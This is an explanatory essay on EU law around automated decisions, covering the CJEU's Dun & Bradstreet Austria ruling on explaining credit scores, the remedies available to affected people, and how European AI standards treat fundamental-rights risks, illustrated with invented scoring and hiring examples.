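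### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The customer, called CK in court documents, wanted to know how the check had reached that result, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that ran it, treated its method as a trade secret. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sets out how companies must explain automated decisions.

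CK had won long before that but gained little from it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about its method. The firm challenged the order and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand the result. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new.

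CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the explanation appeared to be untrue. It described her credit standing as very good, although the profile behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

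### Why a formula is not an explanation

The GDPR entitles people who face an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU read this as a right to an explanation. Even if the calculation is complex, a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to someone's data, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used to reach the result. If the real profile differed from the one that Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the firm also has to explain the difference. The OECD is more lenient, since it asks for explanations of individual results only "where feasible and useful".

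The CJEU derived this standard from the explanation's purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, someone subject to a fully automated decision can generally give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. She can't do this properly without knowing the reasons for the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*.

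An invented scoring rule shows the difference. A firm estimates the risk that an applicant won't pay as

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −3.2 + 0.9*m* − 0.15*y* + 1.1*d*

Here *m* is the number of bills the applicant missed in the past two years, *y* is the number of years at the current address, and *d* is 1 for people in certain postal districts and 0 for everyone else. The firm advises its clients to refuse anyone with a risk above 15%. An applicant in one of those districts has missed one bill and has lived at the current address for one year.

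| What changes | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | Refusal |
| No missed bill | 9.5% | Acceptance |
| Four years at the address instead of one | 14.2% | Acceptance |
| An address in another district | 7.9% | Acceptance |

Few applicants could make much use of the formula, but the table is easy to use. If the missed bill was the previous tenant's, the applicant can see from the table that correcting the mistake would reverse the refusal.

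The firm could also abuse this method by choosing which row to send her. "You would have been accepted without the missed bill" is true, short and clear, but it conceals that her district counted for more than the bill did, and the district may be a proxy for ethnicity. The CJEU requires that people learn which of their data a company used, so she should at least find out that the firm used her district. But the judgment doesn't specify which variations a company has to report. A sensible rule would be to report every change that would have reversed the decision by itself.

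CK's expert had wanted the formula in order to check whether the explanation was true, which can't be established from a plain-language letter alone. The CJEU left most of this checking to authorities and courts.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests have to be weighed in each case and a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

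A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than she needs to exercise her rights effectively, and it should look for a way to inform her without harming others. Protecting a secret can't justify refusing her all information.

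The list of scores that CK's expert asked for is a good test of this procedure. If people with nearly the same data as CK received much better scores, the firm's account of its method is probably wrong. But the list might reveal her neighbours' finances. A judge can compare the scores without showing them to CK, or give her a version without names, though in a small district she might still recognise someone.

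This is also tiered access, but unlike in METR's work at Anthropic, the company can't end the arrangement when it dislikes the result, because the law requires Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the information. The applicant still has to trust a judge or official who may know little about statistics, and the decision may come long after she has found another phone contract. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna.

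Explanations can reveal the scoring formula. In the invented example, the starting value of −3.2 and the three weights are secret. Anyone who knows an applicant's exact risk can calculate *z*, since *z* = ln(risk/(1 − risk)). Four applicants with suitably different data could therefore compare their letters and solve four equations for the four secret numbers. The firm can make this much harder by reporting only whether each change would lead to acceptance. A model with millions of parameters would be far more difficult to reconstruct from such letters, so detailed explanations are most likely to expose the formulas of firms that use the simplest methods.

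### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Scoring firms used to argue that they made no decisions themselves, because the bank or phone company did. The CJEU addressed this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, and a woman who had failed to get a loan.

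The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of its score, and the bank could hardly explain a method it doesn't know.

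The ruling closes one gap but leaves a smaller one, because a lender can still say that the score was only one of several factors. The applicant will rarely know enough about how the lender makes decisions to disprove this. A human signature doesn't prove meaningful human involvement either. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers lost their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

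Article 86 of the AI Act applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision must significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but software for detecting financial fraud is not.

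CK could use the GDPR against the scoring firm and Article 86 against the phone company. But Article 86 gives her a right only to an explanation, not to a review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. She probably couldn't rely on it before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on it to define which systems are high-risk.

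### What is changing in 2026

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers a stronger right than Article 86 does. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even alongside human judgement, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive wouldn't have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract, though it might have if she had bought the phone itself on credit.

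The GDPR rights may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. One change concerns the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. Turki notes that, at present, a company's use of this exception can be challenged on the grounds that a human could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer show that automation was unnecessary. EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

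The Commission also wanted to make it easier for companies to refuse requests for access to personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the platform's software matched, paid and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court largely required Uber to disclose what they had asked for. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, co-author of a trade union study that Turki reports on, warned that employees whose employer monitors them illegally may have no way to prove it.

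The EU's member states have softened parts of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council, where the governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft of 21 May, again described a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but kept a statement that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. On access, it required the company to demonstrate that a request was abusive. Its examples of abuse included offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit and making one with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure. The second example could create problems for applicants, because a company facing a lawsuit may well feel that any request for evidence adversely affects the procedure.

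None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which Parliament and the governments have to negotiate.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Trade secrecy is one defence of an opaque score. Another is that a model people can understand would make more mistakes and so wrongly refuse more honest borrowers.

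The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She distinguished an *interpretable* model, whose workings people can follow, from a black box with a second program that explains it afterwards. She argued that the second program can't be fully faithful, because if it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, a lender that sends 10,000 explanations will send about 1,000 that describe a different calculation from the one behind the refusal, and neither the lender nor the applicants can easily tell which. CK seems to have received an explanation that didn't match the calculation, whatever the cause.

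Rudin also denied that black boxes are usually more accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments. When many models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. In a 2018 competition run by the American credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which they found was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

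The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that carefully verifying a model's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works. He pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that work without anyone knowing quite how. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis. A lender's interests differ from an applicant's, because the lender can profit from a model that is accurate on average but unfair to her. The applicant therefore has more need of reasons she can check.

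In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues tested models with people and found that those researchers call interpretable weren't necessarily easier to understand than black boxes with explanations. An applicant may not understand a points system with forty factors, even if it is fully disclosed. Rudin accepted that good interpretable models can take more skill and effort to build, and her case for using them was weaker for images and text.

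More recent results mostly support Rudin on data like that used in credit scoring, though the less interpretable models have improved. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven *generalised additive models* with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model draws a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much another year at the same address changes the score. Across 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

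In the same year, however, Hollmann and colleagues published *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, which describes TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Nobody can read its workings as a list of points. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it scored 0.939 on average, against 0.752 for CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. A newer version, TabPFN-2.5, beat XGBoost, another popular tree method, on every small and medium-sized classification dataset in its developers' tests, with both on default settings.

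These figures may overstate the gap. The scores of 0.939 and 0.752 are *normalised*, so the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the best method ranks a defaulting borrower above a reliable one 80% of the time and the worst does so 78% of the time, a normalised difference of 0.187 amounts to less than 0.4 percentage points. A win on every dataset also doesn't show how large the wins were. Neither comparison was with a carefully built interpretable model, and a lender would need such a comparison to show that explainability reduces accuracy.

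Benchmarks also treat the data in each file as correct, but some real files contain errors, such as another tenant's missed bill. If a black box decides 500 more cases correctly per 100,000, an interpretable model matches it once 500 more applicants per 100,000 use its explanations to find and correct an error that changed the decision. A benchmark cannot show how many applicants would do this, but a lender could find out by counting successful corrections.

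SCHUFA, which had kept the weights of its old score secret, announced in 2025 a new score that consumers can work out themselves from twelve criteria. The company's business depends on predicting defaults, and it evidently thought a transparent score would still serve that business. A credit-scoring firm that says accuracy requires opacity should therefore be believed only if it has tried a good interpretable model and can show how much accuracy it lost.

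### Leaks and gaming

Explanations can also reveal private information about people in a model's training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tried to infer from a model's explanations whether a particular person's record was in its training data. One common type of explanation, which measures how sensitive the result is to each piece of input, revealed a significant amount of information about individual records. If everyone in the training data had gone bankrupt, learning that a neighbour's record was included would reveal that the neighbour had gone bankrupt. Explanations that quote the records of similar past customers are riskier still, because they disclose parts of real records directly.

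Applicants can also use explanations to improve their scores without becoming more likely to pay. Someone who learns that four years at an address would have been enough may falsely report an earlier moving date. But if she learns that missed bills count against her and starts paying on time, she becomes a better customer. A firm worried about gaming can verify the facts that are easy to fake, or give them less weight. It has little reason to hide factors such as payment history, which applicants can improve mainly by paying their bills on time.

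These risks affect how much detail a company should give and to whom. They are a poor reason to refuse CK an explanation about her own data, since a letter to one person reveals little about anyone else.

### From explanation to remedy

Once CK understands her score, she can ask the firm to correct any false data. If the data are right but the firm's rule is unreasonable, she can contest the decision and ask for a human review. The reviewer may just confirm the score, for the same reasons that human oversight is unreliable elsewhere. Even a better score wouldn't oblige the phone company to accept her, because the GDPR gives nobody a right to a contract.

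The GDPR also allows people to claim compensation. CK would have to prove that the firm broke the GDPR and that this caused her damage. The CJEU ruled in another Austrian case in 2023 that a breach alone isn't enough. The damage needn't be serious, but a lawyer would probably cost far more than a court would award for a lost €10 contract. If the score was wrong but the firm broke no data protection rule, she has no claim under the GDPR.

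In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, which is very hard for an outsider to prove. In February 2025, about two weeks before the judgment in CK's case, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have helped people who had a good claim but no access to the evidence. To get damages for a bad score, they would still have had to show fault and a kind of damage that their national law covers.

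The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, doesn't fill this gap. It treats software as a product, so people can claim for defective AI without proving fault. But it allows compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It doesn't cover discrimination or the loss of a phone contract.

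### The OECD's sixth step

The OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, published in February 2026, covers remediation much more fully. It is for companies that supply the inputs for AI systems, build the systems or use them, and the sixth and last step of its framework is "providing for or co-operating in remediation when appropriate". The OECD says existing frameworks address remediation and the involvement of affected people "less comprehensively". Its list of related provisions for the sixth step supports this. The list names seven other frameworks, including two EU laws and guides from Singapore, Australia and the UK, but not the AI Act or any ISO/IEC standard.

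A company that has caused or contributed to harm should try to restore the person to the situation she would have been in without it. The OECD lists further remedies for when this isn't possible or isn't enough, including money, medical or legal help, an apology, or a change of policy. The remedy should be proportionate to the harm. In CK's case, the phone company might offer her the contract, and Dun & Bradstreet might correct her score, tell other clients who had received it, and look for customers with the same problem. The last measure could matter most, because a faulty rule usually affects more than one person.

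The OECD expects less from a company that is linked to the harm only through a business partner. Such a company should use its influence on the partner. For example, a shop that buys scores from a firm with no complaints procedure could demand one before renewing its contract, but a small shop would have little influence over a large scoring firm.

All of this guidance is voluntary, although the OECD points out that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. Under the guidance, companies should also consider commercial secrets, but they must still try in good faith to inform the people affected. An endnote adds that they need not disclose information that could endanger their competitive position unless investors need it to avoid being misled. There is no matching exception for people like CK. Under the GDPR, a court can order disclosure of a trade secret to her,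 so European law is better for the affected person on this point than the OECD guidance.

Complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies go to *National Contact Points*, offices that governments set up to promote the guidelines and help resolve disputes. Any person or organisation can bring a case against a company in the country where the company is based or where it operates. The contact point offers mediation or a similar procedure if both sides agree to it. It must publish a final statement, which can include recommendations. It can't force the company to take part, disclose its scoring formula or pay compensation.

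This route suits a trade union that objects to the scoring of thousands of drivers better than an individual with a small claim. The union may get a long negotiation and useful publicity. The individual can complain without suing, but a company that isn't afraid of bad publicity can ignore her.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had pushed for strong guidance, was disappointed with the result. It said the OECD's guidance lacked a full list of the harms AI can do, covered government misuse of AI too briefly, and only implied the gaps on remedy in other laws and standards. That last criticism is fair. Few frameworks set out what a company should put right, though most set out what it should explain, so "less comprehensively addressed" is a mild description. OECD Watch still recommends that campaigners use the guidance, because it gives them an agreed text to cite.

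| Route | What it can give the applicant | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access request | Her data and an explanation | The refusal stands |
| GDPR right to contest | A human review | Only for fully automated decisions; the reviewer may agree with the score |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The deployer's explanation of the system's role | No review and no compensation |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and a review | Only for consumer credit; the lender may refuse again |
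| GDPR claim for damages | Money | She must prove a breach, damage and the link between them |
| National Contact Point | Mediation and a public statement | The company can decline to take part |

### Whether an explanation is enough

Since the OECD principles put the right to challenge an output under transparency, a company could argue that it has met its duty once it has clearly explained CK's score to her in a letter. The letter is enough if the score was right, because she then needs no remedy, and knowing the reasons may help her get a contract elsewhere.

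When the score was wrong, the argument fails because, under the OECD's wording, the information should "enable" people to challenge the output. CK cannot effectively challenge her score if nobody has to answer her letter. The CJEU similarly tied the content of an explanation to the right to contest. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow a person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". At a minimum, then, the transparency principle requires someone who will consider the challenge and has the authority to change the result.

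Even on a generous reading, transparency doesn't require compensation. A duty to remedy the harm has to come from accountability, where the EU's expert group placed redress in 2019, or from a law that requires someone to pay compensation. EU law currently offers CK very little of either for a wrong score that breaks no data protection rule.

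## Whether fundamental rights can be treated as risks in European AI standards

The law offers someone like CK little once she has lost a contract because of a wrong score, so a lot depends on whether the company prevented the mistake. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to find and reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. When JTC 21 set out to write a standard for this, ISO/IEC already had standards on AI risk, but the committee couldn't simply adopt them because "risk" means something else in them. A harder question was whether a company can treat a possible violation of someone's rights the way it treats the possibility that a toaster catches fire.

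### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives may be an organisation's own, such as profit or a good reputation, and the effect may be welcome. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide to managing AI risks, builds on ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001, *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty" and explains in a note that an effect is a deviation from the expected, "positive or negative", so the chance that a company will sell far more than it planned counts as a risk.

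Under Article 3 of the AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Neither an unexpected profit nor a loss that hurts only the company's shareholders is a risk in this sense.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the ISO/IEC definition of safety, defines risk in nearly the same words as the AI Act, and makers of toys and machines have long worked with it. But its definition of harm doesn't cover rights. The EU kept the product safety definition of risk and added fundamental rights to the list of things a product can harm. In *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, André, a Commission official, described the result as product safety legislation plus a "fundamental rights' layer". According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, this distinguishes the Act from other EU product safety rules. Engineers therefore knew the definition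 of risk but had little experience applying it to rights.

### One hiring system in two risk registers

A risk register lists what might go wrong and rates each entry. Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs and recorded interviews. The table shows how the vendor might fill in a register under each definition. The entries and ratings are invented.

| What might happen | Risk to the vendor's objectives | Risk under the AI Act |
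|---|---|---|
| The software marks down gaps in a CV, which mostly affects mothers | Low: few applicants will find out and sue | High: women lose interviews |
| It misunderstands applicants who stammer | Low: a few complaints | High: disabled people lose interviews |
| Someone steals the recorded interviews | High: fines and bad publicity | High: strangers see private information |
| Employers fill vacancies twice as fast as expected | Positive: more sales | No entry |
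| A competitor halves its price | High: lost sales | No entry |

The theft gets a high rating in both registers because it harms the applicants and also exposes the vendor to fines and bad press. The CV gaps do the vendor no comparable harm. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 2,000 women a year, one in 1,000 of them finds out and sues, and each case costs the vendor €20,000. The vendor can expect to pay €40,000 a year, so if a repair costs €150,000 a year, it is cheaper to leave the software alone. If better explanations allowed one woman in 100 to find out and sue, the lawsuits would cost €400,000 a year, more than the repair.

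The number of women wrongly rejected is the same in both cases. A vendor that counts only risks to its own objectives can therefore reduce its risk by being less transparent.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. If a vendor adopted fair treatment of applicants as one of its objectives, its register under the standard would look much more like its register under the AI Act. But under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and a note refers it to other guidance on the amount of risk it is "willing to pursue or retain". Under the AI Act, applicants' rights count whether or not the vendor has made them an objective.

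An omission from the register also affects the other duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that risk management helps a provider determine what level of human oversight is "effective" and which properties of its data are "appropriate". If stammering isn't in the register, the vendor has no reason to collect recordings of people who stammer or to advise recruiters to listen to those interviews themselves.

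### Why the Commission asked for new standards

At first, it seemed that international standards might be enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023) found that they partly covered those requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 was published that December, and *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt it and that it would become a harmonised standard.

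By the end of August 2024, JTC 21's internal work plan, which appeared in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), stated that ISO/IEC 42001 "Will not be harmonised by the EC". JTC 21 had also declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

The JRC's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that international work on AI risk tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. This work also tends to focus on the organisation, while the Act regulates the product. A vendor of hiring software might have a well-run risk committee, trained staff and complete paperwork, and still sell software that can't recognise the speech of people who stammer.

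The JRC also objected that some documents do not set requirements, which a harmonised standard must do because nobody can check whether a company has complied with advice. ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance, so it would be ruled out even if its definition of risk matched the Act's. The JRC wanted providers to prove through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their protective measures work.

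ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the JRC found it "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards gives the same reason for requesting a new quality management standard, and adds that European standards rely on international ones where possible. The JRC thought the new standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission's position makes sense, but it is expensive for companies that sell worldwide. They may now have to run one management system for customers who ask for ISO/IEC 42001 and also show European authorities that they meet a different standard.

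### EN 18286, the new quality management standard

JTC 21's working group agreed unanimously on a draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's newsletter of November 2025. But when the public enquiry closed in January 2026, the draft had not won enough support from national standards bodies, both by the number of countries in favour and by their share of the population. It had also drawn 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's newsletter of February 2026. The comments covered every subject in the draft, so the total doesn't measure how many people objected to its treatment of rights.

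The group set aside five days in London in March for the remaining objections, and a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October.

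CEN's October 2025 draft, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), defines quality as compliance with all the requirements that the AI Act places on providers. This departs from ordinary quality management, which is largely about satisfying customers. The customers of a company that sells hiring software are employers, and an employer may be satisfied with software that discriminates.

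The draft also separates two kinds of risk that a provider might otherwise record in one register. One clause covers risks to the management system itself, for example if the only employee who knows how to test for bias resigns. Another covers risks in making the product. An annex describes how to consult people about fundamental rights and estimate the effects on those the system may harm, but it is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still comply.

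CEN's draft refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228, the unfinished risk management standard, for the scope and strength of the rights. A provider can therefore follow a harmonised standard for its management procedures, but not yet for judging the risks those procedures are supposed to control. The presumption of conformity doesn't fill this gap, because under the European Commission's request it extends only to the requirements a standard covers. Following EN 18286 is good evidence that a vendor is well organised, but much weaker evidence that its software treats applicants fairly.

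### What the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changing its text. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. DLA Piper was right about the adoption but wrong about its legal effect because, as ETUC notes, nobody intends 42001 to be harmonised under the AI Act.

The two standards are now easy to confuse because both have "EN" before their number. Adam Leon Smith, editor of the quality management standard in 2024, warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that mixing up types of standards can lead to misguided compliance strategies. Suppose the hiring vendor shows an employer its EN ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor has found the vendor's management system in order, but the certificate gives no presumption that the vendor or its software complies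 with the Act.

Much of the work behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such as training staff and auditing procedures, is still useful for EN 18286, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table that matches its clauses to those of 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is also for organisations that only use AI, whereas EN 18286 is for providers, so an employer that buys hiring software and wants to manage it responsibly may get more out of 42001.

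### The unfinished standard on risk management

JTC 21 has to use its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, to answer the question that the quality management standard leaves open. In 2024 the working group set up three smaller groups for the draft: one on terminology, one on how it would fit with existing frameworks, and one on when a risk is acceptable.

The group had settled the objections to the definitions by November 2025. In December it was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", in which experts ask the group to look again at how the editor handled a comment (ETUC's newsletter of December 2025). To save time, it had set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of AI risks, planning to return to them in 2026. It completed the draft in December and sent it to the Commission for review before the public enquiry. In July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed the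 standard as under development, along with a checklist for AI risks and a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights.

The missing catalogue matters more for rights than for physical safety, because threats to rights can be harder to recognise. An engineer who designs a press already knows that it can crush a hand. A vendor of hiring software will probably think of privacy and of discrimination against women, but it may not realise that a seemingly practical question about working on Saturdays screens out observant Jews.

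According to ETUC, the draft covers risks to health and safety and to fundamental rights, and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. It includes methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". The same phrase therefore applies to physical injuries and to discrimination by hiring software.

### Can discrimination be an acceptable residual risk?

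Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those they can't eliminate. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides. In most cases the provider will decide first, and an authority may review the decision later.

Critics of this approach argue that rights don't work like product hazards. An airbag occasionally injures a driver, but regulators accept this because airbags save many more lives. A vendor of recruitment software can't justify rejecting one woman because of her sex by pointing out that the software found jobs for ten others. The right belongs to her, and what the others gained doesn't restore it. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities took a similar view of privacy law, saying that companies must respect people's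 rights however low the risk.

The critics also distrust severity scores. Doctors can roughly compare a burn with a broken finger, since both are injuries. It is much harder to say whether losing a job interview is worse than having a stranger read one's medical history. A vendor that rates the severity of the first as 3 and the second as 4 is presenting a moral judgement as a measurement.

The other side replies that EU law routinely limits rights. A tax office that asks a bank for someone's records interferes with that person's privacy, usually lawfully. Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows such limitations if they are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to protecting other people's rights. A few rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, but most are not. Engineers also need a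 criterion they can test. No hiring method, including an interview by a person, is certain never to discriminate, so a standard that required zero risk would forbid them all.

Some human rights organisations also use probability and severity. In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to assessing AI's effects on rights. According to ETUC's summary, the guide calls for structured deliberation on how likely and how severe the harm is, and involves people the system might affect. Rating a threat to someone's rights is therefore less controversial than offsetting it against a benefit to someone else.

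The argument from Article 52 is weaker than it first appears. The Charter is addressed mainly to the EU and its member states, and Article 52 requires every limitation to have a basis in law, which a vendor's risk register does not provide. The EU's equality directives do apply a proportionality test to private employers. They allow a neutral rule that disadvantages a group only if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. That test is also stricter than a threshold for acceptable risk.

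Suppose the hiring software gives applicants for warehouse jobs a language test because workers have to understand safety instructions. The test rejects 300 of every 1,000 immigrants who apply. A shorter test, which uses only the safety instructions, would reject 120 and be just as good at identifying people who might misunderstand a warning. If the vendor's threshold for acceptable risk is 350 rejections per 1,000, it can keep the longer test without looking for an alternative. A necessity requirement would rule out the longer test, because the shorter one serves the same purpose and excludes fewer people. Article 9 supports this approach by requiring providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so a standard could make this comparison compulsory before the vendor decides what risk is acceptable.

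The critics' argument also goes too far if they reject residual risk altogether. When a vendor has tested its software properly and found no discrimination, it knows that the test could have missed some, and it is reasonable to call that possibility a residual risk. Someone has to decide when the vendor has tested enough. But if the test did find discrimination and the vendor has no lawful justification for it, the vendor knows that it is violating people's rights, and no risk rating makes that acceptable. A standard that allowed the term only for discrimination that proper testing might have missed would meet much of the critics' objection and still give engineers something to test.

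### What a risk matrix hides

Many companies rate risks with a matrix. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and accept any risk that scores below a fixed number. Suppose the hiring vendor accepts scores below 8. It scores likelihood as 2 for harms that affect between 0.1% and 1% of applicants, and as 5 for harms that affect more than 30%. It scores the severity of wrongly losing an interview as 3.

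The vendor compares two versions of its software on 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom stammer.

| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly rejected | 40 of 10,000 | 40 of 10,000 |
| Score for all applicants | 2 × 3 = 6, acceptable | 2 × 3 = 6, acceptable |
| Wrongly rejected among those who stammer | 0 or 1 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Score for those who stammer | 2 × 3 = 6, acceptable | 5 × 3 = 15, unacceptable |

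Version X occasionally makes mistakes about any applicant, while Version Y makes mistakes only about people who stammer and rejects two in five of them. A matrix that covers all applicants gives both versions the same score, because it averages a serious disadvantage for 100 people over 9,900 others who don't face it.

The score also treats each rejection as a separate event. Suppose someone who stammers applies to ten employers. If each independently had a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance of all ten doing so would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. But if all ten use version Y, and it makes the same errors with her speech every time, the chance is 40%. If all ten reject her, she loses access to a large part of the job market, which is surely worse than a 3.

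Multiplying likelihood by severity creates another problem. A nearly certain delay of one day for every applicant scores 5 × 1 = 5. A chance of less than one in 1,000 that an update will shut an entire minority out of work scores 1 × 5 = 5. Few people would consider these equally bad, but the matrix ranks them equally, and a busy vendor might deal with the delay first because it is easier to fix.

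The vendor can avoid much of this by scoring each group separately and not letting a low likelihood cancel out a very high severity. The second approach is in the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, under which companies that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe.

Small gaps are hard to detect in small groups, but a failure as large as version Y's is much easier to find. If the software wrongly rejects 40% of people who stammer, the chance that 20 suitable volunteers who stammer would all get through is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. A vendor that thought to run this test would almost certainly see at least one volunteer wrongly rejected.

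### Impact assessments and the Seoul Statement

ISO and IEC have responded to part of the criticism. ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), helps organisations assess how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. It recommends repeating the assessment from design until after the system is on the market. It is meant to complement 42001 and 23894, so a vendor that uses all three would have a place to record its system's effects on applicants who stammer, even if those effects don't threaten its profits.

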